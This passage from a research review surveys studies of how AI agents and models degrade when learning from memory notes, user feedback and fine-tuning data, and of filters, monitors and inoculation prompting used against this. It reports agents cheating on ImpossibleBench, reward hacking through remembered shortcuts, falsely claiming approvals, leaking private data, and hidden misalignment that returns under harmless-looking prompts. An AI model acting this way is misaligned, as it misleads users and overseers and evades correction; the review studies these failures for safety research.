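| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

For most of the models, the agent's own note did much more harm than the full transcript. A note can drop the circumstances that made a lesson reasonable. Sonnet 4.6, for example, recorded one user's impatience over a chore as "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Liang and colleagues call this overgeneralisation in writing. An agent can also overgeneralise in reading, by applying a lesson outside its stated limits. This happens even with full transcripts, which record exactly what the user said and when.

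Fable 5 was the strongest Claude model in the study and resisted best here, but stronger models did not always resist better. In another experiment, agents wrote notes while repairing outdated software tests, where changing the test was the right thing to do. They then worked on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification and an agent can pass only by cheating. The notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 per cent, but raised the weaker Sonnet 4.6's rate by only 4 points. Fable 5's rate rose from 18 to 19 per cent, or from 22 to 34 per cent counting only the runs that finished. Notes about users' feelings also affected Fable 5. After sessions with users who complained that earlier feedback had been too soft, it claimed to find flaws in 54 per cent of sound arguments. Without the notes, no Claude model did so more than 4 per cent of the time.

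These results suggest that reading the notes and deleting the bad ones may not be enough. A judge model rated 93 per cent of 599 permission notes as broader than what the user had said. But notes it rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the broadest, so removing only the broadest notes would have done little to prevent unsafe actions.

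Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose the problem, so the rates don't predict how often it would occur in normal use. They also loaded the note at the start of every session. A system that retrieved notes by relevance might never have retrieved a note about a deleted to-do file for a task involving someone's immigration papers.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools

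Some agents can change more than their notes. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests a personal assistant for a fictional user, Alice, with 89 files of her e-mails, bank records, health data and other personal information. Depending on the experiment, the agent could rewrite the standing instructions it reads before every task, its procedures for keeping and retrieving memories, or its tools (reusable programs and guides to using them).

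The benchmark has 48 task sequences. In the first half of each, the agent does five ordinary tasks, receives feedback on whether it completed them, and may update itself. The researchers then switch learning off and give it five new tasks. The agent can complete these safely, but an earlier lesson might mislead it. A paired agent with the same underlying model does the tasks without learning. The researchers tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

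The learning agents completed more tasks than the paired agents that did not learn, but they also had more safety failures. On the 720 tests in the final set, the learning agents completed 47.2 per cent of the tasks and the paired agents 35.7 per cent. Across all the versions of the tests that the researchers tried, the learning agents had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32 per cent), and the paired agents had 833 in the same number of attempts (24 per cent).

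In one sequence, Grok 4.3 was handling insurance paperwork and wrote itself a permanent instruction to include full membership numbers and provider names in every administrative document. The rule was sensible for insurance forms. Later, Alice wanted to send her friend Bob a casual message saying she might be late for dinner, and the agent included her insurance numbers, bank balance and account number. The paired agent, which had no such rule, left this private information out.

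The failure is not clear-cut, because the request told the agent to include membership numbers and "the specific banking details", though a better agent would have questioned this. Another case is harder to excuse. Kimi K2.5 had written an instruction to assume standard authority whenever a task needed approval. When Alice asked it to tell a vendor's coordinator that a record was still pending, it prepared a document saying that the internal approvals were complete.

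### What the failure rates mean

The dinner request sounds odd because it came from an automated search for requests that would cause failures. Das and colleagues began with tests that the paired agent had passed. A language model, Kimi K2.5, then rewrote each test up to five times to find a version that the learning agent failed and the paired agent passed. Kimi K2.5 also judged whether the failure came from something the learning agent had learned.

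On the final 720 tests, the learning agents failed 43.9 per cent of the time and the paired agents never did. The selection of tests produced the zero and partly explains the 43.9 per cent. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so two identical agents will sometimes disagree. Across all attempts, the paired agent alone failed in 242 cases, about 7 per cent. If learning made no difference, the learning agent alone should fail about as often, and a search through six versions of a test would find at least one such case about 35 per cent of the time. The judge would reject some of these as unrelated to learning, but the gap between 43.9 per cent and zero is still much less impressive than it sounds.

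The counts over all attempts are better evidence. Only the learning agent failed in 514 cases, and only the paired agent failed in 242. If chance explained these disagreements, the two counts should be about equal. The comparison still somewhat favours the paired agent, because it had already passed the original tests and the rewriting targeted the learning agent's weaknesses. The 3,435 attempts also include many versions of the same request, so they provide less information than that many separate tests would. It is reasonable to conclude that learning caused some of the failures, but not that it adds eight percentage points of risk in ordinary use.

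The final tests allow a rough comparison of the three things an agent could rewrite, because all three went through the same search. Agents that rewrote their tools failed on 55.8 per cent of tests, compared with 38.8 per cent for those that rewrote their standing instructions and 37.1 per cent for those that rewrote their memory. One travel tool showed booking references unless the agent asked it to hide them. Once an error like this is part of a program, the agent repeats it without reasoning its way to it again.

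### Memory, tools and weights compared

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had earlier studied learning through weights, memory and tools, and called the harmful changes "misevolution". Their clearest result on memory came from a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, which summarised strategies from its work on software problems. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for malicious code without these summaries and 54.4 per cent with them. Its attack success rate rose less, from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, because many of its attempts to comply failed. The attack success rate of a less capable agent can therefore understate how much less willing it has become to refuse.

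Agents that learn through memory also seemed to become unsafe more suddenly than models whose weights were trained. When models trained on problems they had set themselves, their safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. A customer service agent with a memory behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. Then it gave a customer an unjustified refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. This was one agent, tested on ten questions at a time, so the contrast is suggestive at most. A plausible cause is that a single note in memory can completely control the next response, whereas a single training example changes the weights only slightly.

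The refund shortcut is a form of reward hacking that happens without training. To study it further, Shao and colleagues tested seven models on 40 handwritten cases in which past records linked a shortcut with success. In one case, a medical agent's records linked reassurance with success, and the agent told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The models took the harmful shortcut in 71.8 per cent of cases on average and never took it without the records, though real records would usually be less one-sided.

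To test tool reuse, the researchers gave agents a harmless job that required writing a new program, then a similar job in which reusing that program could be dangerous. For example, an agent might write a program to unpack archives and later run it on an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, 65.5 per cent of these episodes ended unsafely. The programs were often insecure, but the researchers did not compare these agents with ones that wrote a new program each time, so the results don't show whether reuse made unsafe outcomes more likely.

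Shao and colleagues also tried a simple remedy for each kind of learning.

| What the agent learned through | Remedy | Measure | Without remedy | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further safety training | Safe answers | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Memory | A prompt calling the notes references only | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools from the internet | A prompt to check each tool for safety | Refusals of tools containing hidden malicious code | 7.3% | 69.0% |

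None of the remedies solved the problem, and neither the memory prompt nor the safety training restored the original level of safety. The table's rows use different models and tests, so they can't show which kind of learning is safest. One advantage of memory, not shown in the table, is that deleting all of it undoes all of the damage, but the developer also loses everything useful the agent has learned.

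### Keeping the useful notes

A less drastic option is to limit how far back the memory reaches. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked the same questions of office assistants with increasing amounts of past work in memory and of an assistant with no memory. They needed this comparison because harm can rise over time for other reasons. On a real mailbox from the energy company Enron, violations also accumulated for the assistant without memory, because the e-mails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

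When the questions stayed the same, most memory designs caused more violations as they filled up, for example by using one patient's records in a reply to another. On questions chosen because they tended to cause trouble, designs that searched the whole history reached violation rates of 30 to 50 per cent in simulated medical and university offices. A design that kept mainly recent material stayed at roughly 10 to 20 per cent however long the history grew. But an assistant with this design also forgets old lessons, including good ones.

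A system can also test a lesson before storing it. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), each proposed lesson must include the conditions under which it applies. The system adds the lesson temporarily and runs the agent on tasks where it should help, on similar-looking tasks where it should not apply, and on old tasks the agent already handles well. It stores the lesson only if it helps with the first group without doing much damage in the other two. If the lesson fails only in certain situations, the system narrows the conditions once and tests again. Only 3.6 per cent of the lessons that passed turned out to be harmful.

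The system evaluates a lesson by what the agent does with it, which fits Liang and colleagues' finding that a note's wording is a poor predictor of its effects. It also retrieves a lesson only when the task matches the lesson's stated conditions, so it doesn't rely on the agent to follow them. But it needs tasks whose results a program can check. A program can more easily check a web form than whether an assistant was honest with someone who wanted reassurance.

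Developers can also monitor an agent's reasoning before its answer goes out. In a monitor built by Das and colleagues, a classifier looks for risks that enter the agent's plan and stay there, and a language model checks the suspicious cases. On 192 reasoning records from Kimi K2.5, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 per cent of the failures that came from rewritten instructions or memory procedures, but only 54.8 per cent of those that came from tools, where the reasoning can look harmless even when the program causes harm.

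False alarms would matter more in normal use, where harmful outputs are much rarer than in this test. If 1 output in 100 were harmful, the same error rates would produce about 14 false alarms for every harmful output correctly flagged. The monitor also needs the agent's full reasoning. Grok 4.3's developer encrypts it, and GPT-5.6 Luna provides only summaries, in which the difference between learning and non-learning agents largely disappeared.

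Al-Tawaha and colleagues' monitor works earlier, by comparing the retrieved notes with the request before the agent answers. It caught 97 to 98 per cent of violations in the two simulated offices, but its reported scores imply that only about half of its alarms were correct. That may be acceptable here, because the system can respond to an alarm by answering without the notes. Doing so makes the agent somewhat less useful on that one task but leaves its memory intact.

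All of these remedies assume that the lessons stay outside the model, but some developers want to train them into its weights. Deleting a bad note would then no longer remove the lesson. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) extract lessons from a model's use and train the model on them in repeated rounds. On text-based games, the model became more accurate with each round. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026) studies how to make such training more stable, and warns that it may also reinforce incorrect, biased or unsafe patterns in the stored experience.

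## Choosing and weighting the data

Before training on chats, votes or an agent's notes, a developer has to decide which examples to use and how much each should count. The earlier hypothetical update, with 70 good examples and 30 bad ones, relied on a filter that could tell most of them apart. In practice, a developer can judge each example by itself, judge the person who supplied it, or estimate how training on it would change the model.

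### Helpers and trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, compared judging individual examples with judging the people who supplied them. Their benchmark, SafetyMix, trains a classifier with 128 million weights to label messages as safe or unsafe. It tests how well a model can learn from unreliable people, but not how this affects the model's values, because it doesn't train a chatbot.

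Each simulated user supplies about ten messages and labels each one safe or unsafe. The messages come from a collection written by crowdworkers, and 10 per cent of the messages in it are unsafe. For half of the collection, the crowdworkers tried to write messages that would be hard for a classifier to label correctly, such as insults without swear words. The training set has 200 messages, half from honest helpers and half from trolls. Ordinary trolls give the wrong label 80 per cent of the time, so about 80 of the 200 labels are wrong. The test uses 1,000 correctly labelled messages and averages the error rates for safe and unsafe ones.

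The filters work without a list of trusted users. The program splits the training data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses the model to predict the labels in the remaining part. It repeats this until every message has a prediction. If the model gives a message probability p of being unsafe, the trust score for the user's label, f, is p when the user chose "unsafe" and 1 − p when the user chose "safe". A low f suggests a wrong label.

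The simplest filter removes every message whose label the model disagrees with. Another removes all the data from any user whose labels it disputes too often. A softer method scores each message x with

α·f(x) + (1 − α)·(the mean f of the user's other messages)

and removes it if the score is too low. Suppose α is 0.5 and two users each supply a message with an f of 0.6. If the first user's other messages average 0.2, the score is 0.4. If the second user's average 0.9, the score is 0.75. A threshold of 0.5 drops the first message and keeps the second, although the model trusted the two labels equally.

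| Treatment of the data | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Trolls who supply only disguised unsafe text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious messages from the rest | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Soft user-level score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Soften the labels | 4% | 24% | 21% |
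| Remove all troll data perfectly | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The table shows that against ordinary trolls, judging messages cut the error rate from 31 to 19 per cent, and judging both users and messages cut it to 12 per cent. Removing users entirely did less well because even trolls label some messages correctly. Perfect removal still had an error rate of 8 per cent because it left fewer examples to learn from.

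The best filter caught 83 per cent of the troll examples, but only 54 per cent of what it discarded was troll data. Those figures imply that it threw away more than half of the training set. Filtering was still worthwhile because so many of the labels were wrong. When there were no trolls, however, removing messages or users raised the error from 4 per cent to 5 or 6.

Softening the labels is a form of weighting that keeps every message but replaces the user's label with a weighted average of that label and the model's own prediction. Suppose the user chose "unsafe", the model gives that label a probability of 0.3, and the user's label gets 80 per cent of the weight. The model then trains towards a probability of 0.86 instead of 1. Softening does no harm when everyone is honest, but it helped less against ordinary trolls.

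Ju and colleagues also tested the soft user-level score on 527 messages that the public had sent to BlenderBot 3, using crowdworkers' labels of which were bad. The score identified bad messages more accurately than a filter that classified each message on its own. BlenderBot 3x was trained with a related method, which discarded liked messages from users who had written unsafe ones.

### Where filtering made things worse

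The most troubling results are in the last column of the table, where the trolls supply only disguised unsafe messages and label them all safe. Every method that removed data raised the error from 21 per cent to between 28 and 38 per cent, and softening the labels left it unchanged.

One likely reason is that the filter learns from the data it is supposed to check. All the disguised insults in the training set carry the label "safe", so the model learns to classify such text as safe. It then rates the trolls as reliable and may rate helpers who label unsafe messages correctly as unreliable. The message filter's results fit this explanation, since it caught only 12 per cent of the troll examples, and 71 per cent of what it removed was good data.

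Removing whole users gave the highest error of all, even though that filter removed 63 per cent of the troll data and nothing else. The paper doesn't explain this.

This setting is also the closest to raw conversations. BlenderBot's users didn't label their messages, so a model that just imitated the users would treat every message as acceptable. A developer in this position needs some trusted judgements from outside the contaminated data, like the crowdworker ratings that improved BlenderBot's reward model.

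### Whose judgement counts

A user-level score measures how often a person agrees with a model trained on everyone's labels. In SafetyMix, each message has a known correct label, so persistent disagreement is good evidence of trolling. On contested questions, the same score could penalise an honest minority or an expert who knows more than most users.

Screening people for consistency has a similar problem. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from data of the kind used to train reward models. This reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers argue that many ratings aren't real preferences, because people answer without having an opinion or make one up on the spot. Removing such ratings may be right,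 but the inconsistency didn't cancel out as random noise would, so a developer who filters raters is also choosing which values the model will learn.

Other raters know what they want and misreport it to get their way. Suppose five people rate how strongly a model should show some trait, and their honest answers are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. The mean is 3.2. If one of the people who answered 4 says 50 instead, the mean rises to 12.4, but the median stays at 3. Using the median instead of the mean therefore avoids rewarding exaggeration.

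*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make an existing method produce an almost arbitrarily bad model. But a method that gives nobody a reason to lie may, with k raters, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof uses a classic theorem that a voting rule that gives nobody a reason to lie must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

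The proposed compromise estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median, and allows cautiously for uncertainty. Under further assumptions, raters gain little by lying, and the result approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and ratings grow. These assumptions are demanding. For example, each person's preferences must be a weighted sum of known features, and the model must be able to vary each feature independently of the others. The 1/k limit is a worst case, so it doesn't predict how much an ordinary group of raters would lose.

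*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred malicious votes from one user could shift a model with 7 billion weights towards false claims or insecure code, and that the number of malicious votes mattered more than their share of the data. Except in code, the effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words than when it chose between options. The model's score on a general-knowledge test barely changed. Developers therefore can't count on honest votes to dilute an attack, or on tests of general ability to reveal one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends voting rules that are harder to manipulate, models of how raters differ, and feedback forms that collect more than a simple preference.

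### How strongly an example pulls

None of these methods helps with the harmless data that weakened refusals in earlier experiments, because the people who supplied it did nothing wrong. For this data, the developer has to estimate how each example would affect the model.

In the first-order formula, an example's effect on the values score depends on the inner product ⟨∇M, gᵢ⟩, where gᵢ is the example's gradient. The size of this product is at most the length of ∇M times the length of gᵢ, so an example with a short gradient can't change the values score much in a single small step, whatever it contains.

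Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, choose examples by the length of this gradient. Their method first discards the examples in each batch with unusually high or low loss. It then computes gradients for the rest and keeps the examples whose gradient lengths are closest to the median, enough to make up 20 per cent of the original batch. The method needs no safety examples, but training takes about 1.5 times as long.

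The researchers used LoRA to train three models on four harmless datasets in turn, covering general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. They averaged the results over the training stages.

| Model | Training data | Attack success rate | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) | All | 36.7% | 59.1% |
| | Random selection | 31.1% | 58.9% |
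| | Medium gradients | 10.2% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | All | 44.2% | 46.5% |
| | Random selection | 31.9% | 46.8% |
| | Medium gradients | 18.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | All | 16.6% | 54.2% |
| | Random selection | 11.8% | 55.0% |
| | Medium gradients | 6.0% | 58.1% |

Some of this gain comes from training on less data. Random selection achieved almost half of the reduction in attack success for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, but only about a fifth for Qwen2.5. The attack success rates also varied widely between stages, and at some stages they were much higher than the average.

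Selection also had a drawback that the task scores don't show: Qwen3 learned less mathematics at first, though it forgot much less of it later. Straight after the mathematics training, it solved 76.6 per cent of the test problems when trained on all the data and 69.9 per cent when trained on the selection. After it had also trained on the medical and reading tasks, the scores were 40.4 and 61.8 per cent.

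Keeping the examples with the shortest gradients instead cut the attack success rates further, to 8.4, 13.3 and 3.0 per cent, but the task scores were 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with medium gradients. This fits the formula, since an example that barely changes the weights can't teach the model much either.

Developers often use gradient clipping, which limits the length of each training step. At its best setting, clipping reduced Qwen2.5's attack success rate only to 31.2 per cent. The examples in the batch still determine the direction of a shortened step, so the choice of examples matters.

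Bach and colleagues propose that examples with long gradients push the model back towards its behaviour before safety training. Models trained on these examples became more similar to the original pretrained model. The evidence from the direction of the gradients is weaker, because it appeared only in parts of the last layer, those parts differed between models, and the correlations were modest.

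The researchers did not test contaminated data, where gradient length would be a riskier guide. Gradient length measures how much an example would change the model, whether the change is good or bad. A user's correction of a factual error might have a long gradient because the model was confidently wrong, while a fluent, flattering answer might have a short one because the model already tends to write that way.

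### Which way an example pulls

A better filter would also measure the direction of the change. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced one way to do this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that a persona vector is the difference between the average activations for answers that show a trait and the average for answers that don't. Researchers can construct the vector from a plain description of a trait such as sycophancy.

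To screen an example, the program compares the training answer y with the answer y′ that the model would have given to the same prompt x. Its score, called the projection difference, is

v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where v is the persona vector and a stands for the average activations. Suppose an answer in the training data scores 2.5 for sycophancy and the model's own answer scores 1.0. The difference is 1.5, so training on the example would probably make the model more sycophantic. If the model's own answer also scored 2.5, the difference would be zero. The example would still be sycophantic, but it would teach the model little that it didn't already do.

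*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the projection difference roughly approximates the product in the first-order formula, with the strength of the trait as M. In the paper's comparison, screening 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the projection difference, 57 seconds with a simpler method that scores only the training answer, and almost 20 minutes with either of the two gradient methods.

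In their first tests, the researchers built four datasets that were half good and half bad, and removed the examples that each method ranked worst. The quick methods did well when the bad examples resembled the test questions, as with harmful opinions, but were much less reliable when the connection was indirect. For instance, training on faulty mathematics can make a model express malicious views, but the simple score sometimes failed entirely to find the examples responsible. The best gradient method worked on all four datasets.

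They then took a Qwen model that had never been trained to follow instructions and trained it on the English part of a collection of conversations written by volunteers. About 2 to 3 per cent of the whole collection was toxic.

| Training data | Conversation skill (out of 100) | "Evil" score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 0.5 |
| All | 67 | 2.3 |
| The safest 5%, by the simple score | 67 | 0.8 |

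On these measures, dropping 95 per cent of the data removed most of the harm, which was small from the start, and did not reduce the model's skill. This result probably depends on what the model had to learn. A model that can already write may need only a few examples to pick up the format of a conversation, but a deployed assistant that must learn many unfamiliar tasks would lose more skill from the same cut.

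### Screening for compliance

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a similar score to find harmless examples that would make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. They take 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and subtract the average activations for the refusals from those for the harmful answers. They then measure how far each training answer would move the model in the resulting direction. To save time, they estimate the model's own answer from its activations at the end of the prompt.

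The researchers trained models on 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, with and without the 2,000 that their method ranked as riskiest. The table gives attack success rates on one set of harmful requests.

| Model | Training data | Before training | After training on all | Riskiest 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3 | Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
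| Llama 3.1 | Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 51.3% |

The filter helped in all six cases, but in five of them the model remained far less safe than before training. The 78.5 per cent in the last row may be a copying error, because the paper gives the same three results, on three sets of requests, for another filter tested on Llama 3, but the other rows don't depend on that figure.

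Stricter selection protected the models much better. Llama 3's attack success rate was 2.0 per cent after training on only the 1,000 Dolly examples with the lowest scores, compared with 37.0 per cent after training on 1,000 random examples. The 2.0 per cent rate is lower than before training, which could mean that the model had also become more reluctant to answer harmless requests.

An ordinary safety classifier did not work as a substitute. Llama 3's attack success rate rose to 66.8 per cent after training on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard, a model that detects unsafe text, scored as safest. This was much worse than with the random examples. Such a classifier detects harmful text, but its scores are little help in predicting how harmless text will affect a model trained on it.

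Zhang and colleagues found that open-ended questions with longer answers tended to do the most damage. Bach and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. In their audit of Dolly, the examples with the shortest gradients preserved safety best, and their answers averaged 201.7 tokens, compared with 11.5 for the examples with the longest gradients. Both teams trained versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on Dolly, so the choice of model or dataset doesn't explain the disagreement, but differences in their training settings or rankings could. Until someone resolves this, answer length is a poor reason to keep or discard an example.

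### Forecasting before training

A developer could also ask a language model to read a whole dataset and predict how training on it would change a model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Forecasting* with more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would clearly increase a given kind of failure, such as deception or sycophancy. The questions covered 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure.

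When simply asked for a forecast, frontier models did about as well as chance. On a test where half of the cases led to the failure, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0 per cent. The researchers' own system reached 69.7 per cent. It uses a language model to sample the data and rate how consistently the samples encourage the failure and how broadly they encourage misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines those ratings with how common the failure usually is and how prone the model being trained already is to it. The researchers tested the system on new datasets and on stronger models than it had learned from.

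A forecast with an error rate of 30 per cent is too unreliable to replace tests after training, but it could help a developer decide which data to inspect first. When the researchers used the ratings to remove examples from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, the trained models chose fewer misaligned answers on multiple-choice questions in most cases. Filtering showed little advantage over keeping all the data in open-ended conversations, so multiple-choice tests can overstate how well it works in use.

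### When bad data are useful

Removing toxic text can also make a model harder to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion weights from scratch on ordinary web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of clean text the same so that any difference between the models would come from the added posts.

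They then tried to make the models less toxic. One method, steering, adjusts the model's activations as it generates text, to move it away from toxic language. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. In the table, lower is better in both columns. The loss is measured on ordinary text, so a rise shows how much a correction has reduced the model's general ability.

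| 4chan share of training text | Correction | Toxicity (out of 100) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 0% | DPO | 38.9 | 2.71 |
| 10% | DPO | 27.5 | 2.73 |
| 0% | Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% | Medium steering | 8.2 | 2.85 |

The models trained with 4chan data were more toxic before correction and less toxic afterwards, with about the same loss of general ability. With steering, the benefit was greatest when 4chan made up around 10 per cent of the text. The researchers think that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with other concepts, so a correction disturbs those too, and that more examples make the representation more distinct. In support of this, simple classifiers applied to the models' activations detected toxic text slightly better in the model trained with 4chan data.

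This experiment doesn't show that developers should train deployed models on abusive conversations. A large model has already seen plenty of abuse in pretraining, so more may not help. Li and colleagues also studied only toxic language, which is easier to recognise than flattery or dishonesty. The added text reduced toxicity only when combined with a later correction, and without that correction it made the model's output more toxic. The nearest parallel for interaction data is BlenderBot. Researchers replaced its replies in abusive conversations, and it learned from the edited conversations when to change the subject.

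Adding good examples may matter more than removing bad ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added artificial examples of AI systems behaving well to the text used in a model's first phase of training, and compared versions with and without filtering. With these examples included, filtering brought only marginal improvements, which the researchers thought did not justify its complexity and the risk of losing useful data.

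## Separate prompts, parameters and directions for separate lessons

Filtering and weighting can't separate the lessons within an example. Other methods keep the whole example and try to control how the model learns each lesson. The developer can tie the bad habit to an instruction that nobody will give later, collect it in weights that are easy to delete, or block the direction in which it would move the model.

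### Asking for the bad behaviour

Korbak and colleagues used an early version of this approach in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They scored training text automatically and put one marker before good passages and another before bad ones. The model learned to write both kinds, and in use it always received the marker for good text. This cut undesirable output by up to a factor of ten compared with ordinary training, with little loss of skill.

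Inoculation prompting, which two teams published in October 2025, uses an instruction instead of a marker. The developer takes examples that show both a wanted and an unwanted behaviour, adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to each prompt, and fine-tunes on the unchanged answers. After training, the model gets prompts without the request.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first showed the effect with two harmless habits. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to school maths questions rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. The separation wasn't perfect, because the Spanish instruction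 also made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the habit less surprising. Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.02 after an English question. The gradient of the loss with respect to that word's score is the probability minus 1, or −0.98, so training raises the score strongly. If an instruction to speak Spanish has already raised the probability to 0.95, the gradient is only −0.05, and training changes the score little. The capital letters are as surprising as before, so the model still learns them.

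The same method reduces emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code were much less malicious in general when their training prompts included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". But they still wrote insecure code, even when prompted without the instruction. A developer training on user data would want to prevent that too, and would need to include an instruction to write insecure code in the training prompts.

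In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used instructions that asked for the specific bad behaviour in the training data. In one experiment, every training answer to a programming problem just returned the fixed value that the visible test expected. The added instruction asked for code that would work only on that test. With two of the four instructions tested, the model solved more problems properly than it had before training, even though none of the training answers was a proper solution. It had probably still learned from them to follow instructions and write valid Python. In another experiment, models trained on rude but persuasive Reddit replies became less abusive with most of the instructions, and slightly more persuasive.

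How much the method helps varies widely. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, it cut misaligned answers from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent in three models with 6.9 billion weights. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller effect in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, where the average rate across four datasets of bad code and bad advice fell from 18.8 to 11.5 per cent. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 1.2 per cent in the same model after similar training, but the training steps were a tenth of the size, which may have left less misalignment to prevent.

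The wording of the instruction also matters. Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that best elicited the bad behaviour before training usually protected best against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked against sycophancy, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

Sycophancy is also a harder target, because a model that has stopped agreeing with a false claim may still fail to correct it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* repeated the experiment on a maths task designed to rule out shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user.

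### When the behaviour comes back

An inoculated model has still trained on the bad behaviour, and prompts that resemble the training prompts can bring it back. When Kwon and colleagues restored the malicious-assistant instruction, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 1.2 to 48.1 per cent. Some of that rise may be obedience, since the instruction is an explicit request for malice.

Harmless prompts are better evidence. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same instruction, then gave it system prompts that a business customer could easily write, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". It gave misaligned answers under these prompts too, while the original model and one trained on secure code did not.

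After inoculation, even an instruction that means the opposite of the training prompt can trigger the unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 trained on answers that matched Hitler's biography claimed to be Hitler 31 per cent of the time when questions used a special format. The researchers inoculated it with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, most of the inoculated models made the claim no more than 1 per cent of the time. They made it nearly every time when the training instruction was restored, and at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results depend heavily on the wording, since a different inoculation prompt left a much narrower trigger.

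Dubiński and colleagues found the same problem after two common treatments other than inoculation: mixing bad data with good data, and training on good data afterwards. In the table, the cue is a request to fill in a Python template, except in the last row, where it is a note that the material is for a class.

| Training | Model | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Misaligned, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
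| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.4% |
| Insecure code, openly requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1% |

The first two rows matter most for learning from users, because interaction data also mixes good and bad examples. A model retrained on it could pass every ordinary test and misbehave only when a request resembles the bad part of the data. The last row qualifies the earlier finding that stating an innocent purpose made insecure code harmless as training data. GPT-4.1 still showed some misalignment under the right prompt, although GPT-4o's misalignment rate with the same cue was only 0.3 per cent.

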